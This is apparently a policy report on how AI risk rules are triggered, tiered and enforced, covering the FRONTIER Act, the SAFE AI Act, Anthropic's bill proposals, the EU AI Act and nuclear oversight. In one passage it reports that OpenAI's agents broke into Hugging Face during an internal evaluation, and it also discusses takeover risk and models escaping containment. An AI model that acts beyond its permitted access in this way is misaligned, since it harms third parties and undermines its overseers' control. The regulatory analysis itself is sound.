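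A regulator can also use a forecast to adjust a limit over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a cap on how fast a company may scale up, which the regulator moves as evidence arrives. Evidence comes both from scaling up, which may be irreversible, and from waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This result supports adjusting limits gradually, but the proof assumes that the regulator can observe how far the company has scaled up and can fully enforce the cap.

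### Timing: how far models move before a rule starts

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose that after models reach a trigger, the regulator needs 18 months to hire staff, prepare tests and begin enforcement. At the estimated rate, task length would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. If the models could do 10-hour tasks when they reached the trigger, their successors could do 320-hour tasks, or eight weeks of full-time work, on the first day of enforcement.

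Infrequent testing adds to the delay. In six months, task length grows a little more than threefold, so a model that falls just short of the trigger in one test may be far past it by the next. In the worst case, the two delays together last 24 months, during which task length grows about a hundredfold.

If legislators want the rule in force before models can do a year's work (about 2,000 hours), they would have to set the trigger at about 20 hours. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 includes 20 hours, so nobody could have told whether the model had reached the trigger. A regulator that was ready to act at once and tested every month could set the trigger at about 1,600 hours. Preparation also benefits developers, because the regulator can then exempt many harmless models that a 20-hour trigger would cover.

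The growth rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, expected growth to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that growth at OpenAI is slower than the forecasts predict. Even if the doubling time were seven months, METR's older estimate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about sixfold during an 18-month start-up period.

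### Cost: how likely the harm has to be

A regulator also has to decide how much risk justifies the cost of acting. A simple rule is to act when

> probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the rule

Suppose an AI-assisted attack would do $1 trillion of damage, and a rule costing $3 billion would prevent 30% of the expected harm. If the attack were certain, the rule would save $300 billion. The rule is therefore worth its cost if the probability of an attack during the period the cost covers is above 1%.

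The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the rule prevents only 3% of the harm, the threshold rises to 10%. Karnofsky cites an estimate that Covid-19 had reduced the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. If an attack did that much harm and the rule prevented the original 30% of it, the threshold would fall to about 0.07%. Two regulators who agree on the probability of an attack could therefore disagree about whether to act.

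If a regulator acts when the estimated chance of an attack is 1%, most of its interventions will look unnecessary. Even if the estimate is right, in 99 cases out of 100 no attack would have happened without the intervention. The regulator should publish its calculation when it acts, because the decision will be harder to defend a year later when nothing has gone wrong.

The AI Futures Project instead bases its limit on what seems achievable. It suggests that each company stay below about a 1% risk per month of existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors. This is its rough estimate of what the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, assuming that full-speed AI development would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover and that the rule would cut this to about 40%. The group calls the limit enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion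 chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The simple cost rule would justify action at a far lower probability for a harm that large. The limit is therefore not a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who declares the trigger met, and who has to prove it

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says that democratic processes, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. Anthropic's experience supports taking the decision away from the developer, which bears the consequences. But the AI Futures Project warns that a government could misuse a risk estimate to punish a company it dislikes, and notes that a limit on computing would apply equally to all frontier companies. For risk estimates, it proposes averaging the views of several outside assessors and giving each assessor the same weight for every company.

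An agency can also fail by putting off the decision. A law could give it 30 days to decide after a developer reports a result near the threshold. If the agency missed the deadline, the safeguards would apply automatically. The developer could appeal, but the safeguards would stay in place until it won.

When tests are ambiguous, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* put it on the company, which had to show that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds before using only ordinary safeguards. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, it might never be able to apply the rule, but a developer can't prove that a model could never help anyone build a weapon.

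A law could divide the burden of proof between the regulator and the developer. The regulator would first have to show, with quick tests, that a model might be near the threshold. The developer would then have to keep the strict safeguards or produce better evidence that the model doesn't need them. For example, if quick tests showed that Corvid's chemistry model might be near the threshold, Corvid could pay for a laboratory trial or leave the filters on.

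### Switching a rule off

Rules that begin in an emergency can easily become permanent, so the law should specify how they end. The right condition for ending a rule depends on what triggered it. A model doesn't lose a dangerous capability with time, so a rule triggered by one should end when better safeguards or public defences have made the capability less dangerous. If an incident triggered the rule, the regulator can lift it once someone independent has confirmed that the problem is fixed. A threshold based on the size of a training run needs regular review, because a run that is exceptionally large now may be ordinary in two years.

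A forecast trigger such as Abaluck's should switch off at a lower level than it switches on. If a pause began at 1% and ended at 0.99%, small changes in the forecast could stop and restart a company every week. A regulator could instead require the forecast to stay below 0.5% for three months before ending the pause.

Nobody can say in advance how long it would take to make a model safe enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements. The most advanced model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk. If all computing went to safety research, making it safe enough would take about 17 months, within the 30 months allowed for development. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed,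 it would take about 34 months. The regulator would then have to accept more danger or a longer delay, during which a foreign rival might catch up.

Pausing development also leaves existing models in use. According to Gan, a pause stops the danger of training a stronger model but not the danger of operating existing ones. If a model already in use caused the alarm, the regulator also needs the power to restrict it.

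### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The case for acting early is that benchmarks show progress has sped up only after developers have done the research behind it. Even close observers were surprised in 2026. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some harms would also be irreversible, so a government that waited for proof could not undo them.

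The case for waiting is that early rules may be bad. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests he was right. Rules that delay models also deprive the public of whatever good those models would have done. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while the government builds the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise supports some preparation despite the uncertainty. It recommends first setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and intervening only if developers exceed them.

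Both sides can therefore support preparation, and the timing example shows why it is urgent. A plan to wait for evidence only works if the government can act soon after the evidence arrives. The objection that Khan raised to OpenAI's proposal, that it relies on things that don't yet exist, applies to triggers too. A government first needs:

- legal power to impose the rule and to see unreleased models, computing records and internal forecasts
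- secret test sets, and staff who can run them and judge the results
- a written decision on what happens when the trigger is met, who hears appeals and how the rule ends

It is harder to decide whether to restrict development before the evidence is clear. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order a pause with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. A pause is crude, but having that option weakens the argument that detailed limits should be imposed now just because they take time to develop.

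The regulator should also rehearse its response to a model crossing the threshold. An official could give it an invented test result and record how long it took to confirm the result, notify the developer and get the safeguards in place. If the exercise took four months, the legislature would know that the length of tasks models can complete could double before the rule took effect, and could lower the threshold to allow for it.

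## How tiers are written into law in the United States and the European Union

Once legislators have chosen a trigger, they have to decide which companies it covers, what they must do and what happens to those that don't comply. American laws and bills on frontier AI sort developers by the size of their models and budgets. The European Union mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for, with a separate tier for the largest general-purpose models.

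### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also follow their published framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

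The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that fine. For a large developer, the maximum fine per violation is roughly the price of one moderate audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, since its amendment, closely resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

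Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes audits compulsory. Frontier developers must publish a framework, update it every year and undergo an annual independent audit, which assesses compliance rather than adequacy. According to Transparency Coalition, the law also covers auditors' access and the publication of their results. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a law firm's overview.

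### Three companies under the FRONTIER Act

The clearest tiered design is in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Their earlier draft had one main tier, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The July bill has three tiers and counts spending on AI as well as revenue. Suppose it applied to Corvid and two other imaginary companies, Wren and Heron.

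| | Wren | Corvid | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Revenue over 36 months | $30 million | $600 million | $25 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $400 million | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| Tier | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Threshold for the tier | A model above 10^26 operations | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending |
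| Compulsory outside check | None | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit, plus a licensed IVO that reports at least every six months |

Wren has to publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents within 72 hours, but nobody audits Wren. Since Wren doesn't have to write a safety framework, the bill doesn't require it to test for catastrophic risks either. Its report could contain little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

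Corvid must write a framework, follow it, register with the department and pay for an annual audit. Suppose Corvid commits in its framework to keep the chemistry filter on for every customer, and the auditor finds that somebody switched it off for eleven days. Corvid must publish a summary of the finding and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Breaking its own framework is also a violation, which carries a fine of up to $1 million a day, so Corvid could owe up to $11 million.

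Heron never switches its filter off, but the filter blocks only 96% of dangerous requests. If Heron's framework promises no particular figure, the compliance auditor may have nothing to report. The licensed IVO has to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and finds that they are not. The bill sets a timetable for what follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to Heron and the Commerce Department at the same time, so Heron can't keep it from officials.
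2. Within 14 days, Heron tells the IVO what it has fixed or intends to fix.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are enough.
4. By day 30, Heron sends the department a formal response and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The IVO must also file a new report within seven days of learning that an earlier clean finding no longer holds. This deals with the problem of audit reports going out of date between visits.

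Heron can still accept the criticism and do little about it. It can be fined for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the responses, but not for having weak safeguards. The department could, however, write rules that require some fixes, and the bill lets it set minimum requirements for frameworks. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", though one backed by heavy penalties.

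### Gaps in the July text

A company moves up a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds. If some of Heron's founders left to start a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing, the laboratory would stay in Wren's tier. If it also released nothing, it would not have to publish a report. Several investors might well fund such a laboratory, since a company close to automating AI research needs customers less. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap.

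Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. That makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary companies will one day train models this large. But developers are learning to build equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Only Congress could then bring its developer under the law.

The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is also permissive. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Heron's model brings $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 10% chance each year of helping someone do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, half the benefits, so the model passes. An IVO would also have to forecast the benefits, and Heron will offer an optimistic estimate. A limit on the risk alone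 would be stricter and easier to audit.

The top tier could also start late. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the department would have until the end of August to write licensing rules. If on 1 December it licensed the first IVO with room for a client, Heron would have a year to hire an IVO. The first report might then arrive in June 2029, 27 months after enactment. If the department never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin. Congress would at least hear about a shortage, because its audit office would have to report on the market every year.

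### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest enforcement power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

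A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, the order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, which prevents Heron from releasing a smaller copy instead.

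Under the July text, this would be the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that fears political punishment would get written reasons, deadlines and a court that can overturn a final order. The public would lose little, as long as the Secretary was willing to use the power.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

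The July text would have preempted, or overridden, state law by barring states from adding significant duties of their own for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the text would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Trahan's revision drops this ceiling and would let state laws more protective than the federal one survive, according to the section-by-section summary she released on 19 November. Ten days later she had not released the full text, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, so it may have lost the Republican support that made the July version promising.

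It won't always be obvious which law is more protective. If a state required an annual audit from a company like Wren, the state's rule would clearly survive, since the July text requires none. But suppose a state required Heron to publish its audit reports in full but let it hire an unlicensed auditor. That law would be stronger on publication and weaker on the auditor's qualifications. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide in such cases. One solution is to compare individual duties rather than whole laws, so that Heron would have to hire a licensed auditor and publish its reports in full.

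Technology companies would prefer a single set of national rules. Their trade group, the CCIA, estimates that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to what a few state frontier laws would cost companies as rich as Heron. A common reporting form could remove much of the duplication while still letting states ask for more information.

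### Approval before release and inspectors inside

Two newer proposals would give the government more control. One is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

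Under FRONTIER, a model goes on sale unless the Secretary acts. MONITOR requires a license, so a model stays off the market until officials approve it, even if they are slow. Licensing protects the public better when the agency is understaffed, but it also delays harmless models, and the agency would be under pressure to clear its backlog by approving models quickly.

Approval before release also comes too late to prevent some harms, because models can cause them during internal testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions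 that their models took against third parties.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast AI improves, by requiring a company to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or the inputs used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because an agency can count chips, while METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was too wide to show whether a company had exceeded a twofold limit.

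The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months, by which time models could be far more capable. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Still, the first report under the top tier of the July FRONTIER text could take even longer.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want a federal minimum that states can add to. In Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, welcomes the room the bill leaves for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

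A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how a law's definitions can defeat its purpose. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after a serious incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not have applied to the breach, which involved an unreleased model and began inside a test.

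Another gap in the bill is that it covers only operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so it could be exempt during its first months, when people know least about it.

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects passage to be difficult even though Democrats will then control Congress, because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

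### Anthropic's two proposals

Since June 2026 Anthropic has been promoting a plan for legislation, the Advanced AI Framework. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

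Those figures match FRONTIER's. The important difference is who has to win in court. Under FRONTIER, the developer has to stop the model first and can challenge a final order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not stopping the model.

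The evaluators would also certify themselves, without a licence or any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. This is very likely when clients choose their auditors, and the Gujarat experiment showed how bad such audits can be. Hashim thinks the draft is better than FRONTIER in two respects: its rules on company security, and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

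On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a considerably stronger outline. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports, it includes:

- compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's
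- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor

The wait would be just long enough for a review like METR's seven-week study of Anthropic's risk report, provided the auditors could start on the first day. But a fixed wait would end even if they found a serious problem on day 59, and it would then have caused a delay without making anyone safer. The law should therefore extend the wait until the developer has fixed any serious problem.

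Representative Greg Casar thinks all this is too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. They disagree mainly about whether any safeguard could be good enough for the most powerful systems, and less about tiers.

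### Protection instead of punishment

A legislature can also make audits optional and offer a safe harbour to companies that pass, as an early version of California's SB 813 would have done. Companies that expect lawsuits will volunteer, and legislators who dislike new mandates may find the idea easier to accept.

Suppose Corvid faces a 2% chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $500 million, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A safe harbour that removed 80% of that liability would be worth $8 million a year to Corvid, so it would be willing to spend $5 million on an audit and better safeguards.

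Corvid has much less reason to volunteer for an audit when the risk is a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that its model helps someone do $1 trillion of damage, so the public's expected loss is $1 billion a year. Corvid would go bankrupt after losing $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year. The safe harbour is then worth at most $1.6 million, which is less than the audit costs. Safe harbours therefore work best for accidents a company could afford to pay for, and the most capable models need compulsory checks.

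The July FRONTIER text offers legal protection to the auditor instead. A lawsuit against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed could succeed only if someone seriously injured, or the representative of someone killed or seriously injured, proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a good reason to protect auditors, since no small audit firm could insure itself against a trillion-dollar claim. But the immunity would also cover an IVO that was merely careless, as French courts thought TÜV Rheinland had been with PIP's breast implants, although the IVO could still lose its licence. Capping liability at, say, ten times the audit fee would keep some of the firm's money at risk without making the work uninsurable.

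### The charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI supports FRONTIER's independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. When large companies ask for regulation, people reasonably suspect regulatory capture, where an industry gets rules written in its own interest. The usual charge is that leading developers want expensive rules that they can afford and newcomers can't.

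The FRONTIER tiers address that concern fairly well. Wren would have to file a few reports but would not need an audit. Corvid spends $1 billion a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would add 0.1% to its spending. Heron, the kind of company that lobbies for these rules, would have the heaviest duties. Licensing deserves more suspicion, because a two-month wait for approval hurts a start-up with one product and eight months of cash far more than it hurts Heron. An approval system could reduce that unfairness by setting a deadline for routine cases and exempting models well below the frontier.

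Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. Anthropic's October draft would have required little of its evaluators and made models hard to block, while preventing states from doing more. Hashim thinks the draft puts business interests ahead of safety, and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Anthropic calls the policies sensible, and a company that has had trouble with the administration has an honest reason to want a judge involved. Either way, legislators learn very little from a company's support for "regulation". They would learn more by asking which duties the company would have to meet that it doesn't meet already, and who could block its next model.

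### Europe's risk classes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers mainly by how they are used. It bans a few practices and classes a longer list of uses as high-risk. For some other systems, it only requires disclosure that they are AI. It sets no special requirements for most AI, such as spam filters.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the system before sale | When the main duties apply |
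|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions at work, with narrow exceptions | Nobody, because it may not go on sale | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk use | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, face recognition | Usually the provider itself; for some biometric systems, a notified body | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk product | AI safety functions in medical devices or lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body | From 2 August 2028 |
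| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Nobody | Mostly since 2 August 2026 |

The 2026 amendments gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the high-risk duties, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027. As a result, job applicants rejected by a recruitment tool in 2027 will not have the protections those duties provide.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does this itself, and no outsider has to review the system before it goes on sale. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality-management system and technical file against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to show buyers that the product meets EU rules. Authorities can inspect the software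 later and fine the company, but they need a reason to start an inspection.

A notified body is an outside organisation, often a private certifier, that a national government has approved to carry out conformity assessments. The provider usually chooses and pays it, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. Its certificates under the Act can last four years for listed uses and five for regulated products, though a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. These periods are very long for software that its supplier updates every month, though they may be reasonable for a lift.

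The late European standards matter most for face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited only the standard on quality management, so a provider that wanted to finish early would have needed a notified body for a private-sector system. For police and immigration uses, a public authority takes that role. If the remaining standards arrive late, notified bodies could face a queue in the autumn of 2027.

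### The 10^25 presumption

A general-purpose model has no single use, so the Act has separate rules for it. All providers of such models have some duties, mainly to document the model and respect copyright. Heavier duties apply if a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore above the threshold in Europe but below the one in California.

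The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to belong in the tier, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a smaller model and move the threshold in either direction, which avoids the main weakness of the thresholds in FRONTIER.

Conformity assessment doesn't apply to these models, so no notified body examines them. Their providers test and reduce the risks themselves, usually under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office supervises. The office can run its own evaluations and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A model that could help with a cyberattack therefore doesn't need an outside certificate before sale, although a face-recognition system for a shop may need one. The Code's requirement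 for outside evaluators narrows that gap, but it has exceptions and binds only the companies that signed.

Europe's fines are much larger for the biggest companies. A provider of general-purpose models with sales of $400 billion could be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $12 billion. Under the July FRONTIER text, a single year-long breach of the reporting or audit duties would cost the same company at most $365 million, or 0.09% of sales. Defying an emergency order for a year could cost ten times as much, which is still less than 1% of sales. Even the smaller American fine could bankrupt Wren, which has sales of about $10 million a year. American legislators should also set fines as a percentage of turnover, because a flat fine is hardest on the companies that the tiers are supposed to spare.

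### Sorting by use or by developer

The two methods cover different problems. If Perch builds software for ranking job applicants on Heron's model, the EU treats Perch as the provider of a high-risk system. The American frontier laws don't cover that software, because they address harms on the scale of 50 deaths, which a biased ranking would not cause. But if Heron trains a model only to help build its next one, no European use class covers it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models may not help much either, since they mostly concern models on the European market. FRONTIER's IVO would have to assess that internal use.

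Sorting by use puts the duty on a company that can measure the harm. Perch can find out how its tool treats women, but Heron can't easily do that for thousands of customers. The weakness is that companies describe their own uses. Under the Act, a system on the high-risk list can be left out of the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does. New York's employers similarly decided for themselves whether their hiring tools needed an audit.

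Sorting by developer makes it harder for a company to reach a lower tier through a misleading description, because chips and spending leave records. It also gives a regulator half a dozen companies to watch instead of many thousands. FRONTIER counts a developer's affiliates, so Heron can't avoid the rules by splitting into ten small companies. But the method uses size as a proxy for danger, and it does nothing for Perch's applicants.

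A legislature can use both, as the EU does, if it makes clear what each company has to test. Heron should test for dangers that are present whatever the customer does, such as help with weapons, and give Perch enough information to do its own testing. Perch should test how the tool ranks applicants. If the law doesn't make this division clear, each company may assume that the other has done the testing.

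Neither method deals well with a small group that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. The group spends too little to reach a high tier, and if it intends harm, it won't register its use. The last good time to check the model is before the developer publishes its weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The July FRONTIER text treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report. For a model near a dangerous capability threshold, the law should also require an outside assessment and make the developer wait for the result before publishing the weights.

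## How nuclear safety regulators adjust their oversight, and what carries over to AI

American and European AI laws assign companies to tiers based on their size or their product's use, so a careless developer has the same duties as a careful one of the same size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adjusts its oversight of each commercial nuclear plant to how well the plant performs. Every plant gets the same basic inspections. If inspectors find serious problems, they visit more often, and the NRC can eventually order the plant to shut down.

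### An agency with two jobs

The NRC exists because its predecessor had two conflicting jobs. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants were too weak, according to the NRC's *Our History*. To separate the two jobs, the AEC gave regulation its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different location in 1963, but both halves of the agency still answered to the same commissioners.

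By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies. President Gerald Ford signed the law that October. It divided the AEC into the NRC and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

An AI regulator inside the Commerce Department would face a similar conflict, because the department's main purpose is to help American business. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary license auditors and suspend dangerous models. Suppose the department has spent a year promoting a $20 billion export deal for Heron, the largest of the imaginary developers, and an auditor then reports that Heron's safeguards are weak. The Secretary has an obvious reason to hope the auditor is wrong. The AEC's experience suggests that a separate director within the department would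 not be enough. CAISI could stay in Commerce and develop tests, while an agency with no duty to promote AI decided whether to stop a model. (The AEC's double role cost it public trust. That doesn't prove it caused accidents.)

Governments can also undo such a split. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Department of Energy was running a programme to get at least three privately built test reactors working by July 2026, with the NRC only consulting. The department's nuclear office had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up safety reviews. The department points out that the law lets it authorise reactors for research, and describes its process as fundamentally similar to the NRC's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, accuses the department of weakening long-standing safety principles without telling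 the public.

Companies can now reuse data from such programmes when they apply to the NRC for a commercial licence, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC promises to review the data independently, but it is also losing experienced staff. An AI regulator that relied on tests by a department that promotes AI would need enough staff to repeat some of those tests.

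### A licence before the reactor runs

A company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor and to operate it. On the oldest route, it gets a construction permit first and an operating licence later. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a combined licence. The NRC then checks that the builders have met the licence's conditions before the operator loads fuel. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed for 20 years at a time. Throughout, the applicant has to show that the reactor is safe enough.

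In March 2026 the NRC added a third route, which relies more on probabilistic risk assessment. This method traces the combinations of failures that could cause an accident and adds up their probabilities. Applicants on this route propose their own risk measures and targets (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). AI developers do much the same in their safety frameworks, but a reactor company can't start building until the NRC has accepted its proposal.

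Licensing is also getting faster. A 2025 executive order tells the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on renewals within 12. Power Magazine reports that the NRC can collect only limited fees if it misses these deadlines, which gives it a financial reason to stop asking questions. Hearings in which opponents contest a licence also have strict deadlines if the NRC announces them on or after 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

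Congress created a committee of outside experts on reactor safety in 1957, under the AEC, and it now advises the NRC. A rule due to take effect in February 2027 would confine it mainly to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would also lose its right to propose new rules and get an answer within 90 days.

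### Findings in four colours

Once a reactor is running, the NRC supervises it through its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000. At least two resident inspectors work at each plant, and specialists visit. When they find a problem that the operator should have foreseen and prevented, the NRC estimates how much the problem raised the core-damage frequency, the expected number of times a year that a reactor's fuel will suffer serious damage. The estimate determines the finding's colour. The upper thresholds below come from an NRC manual (2015).

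| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

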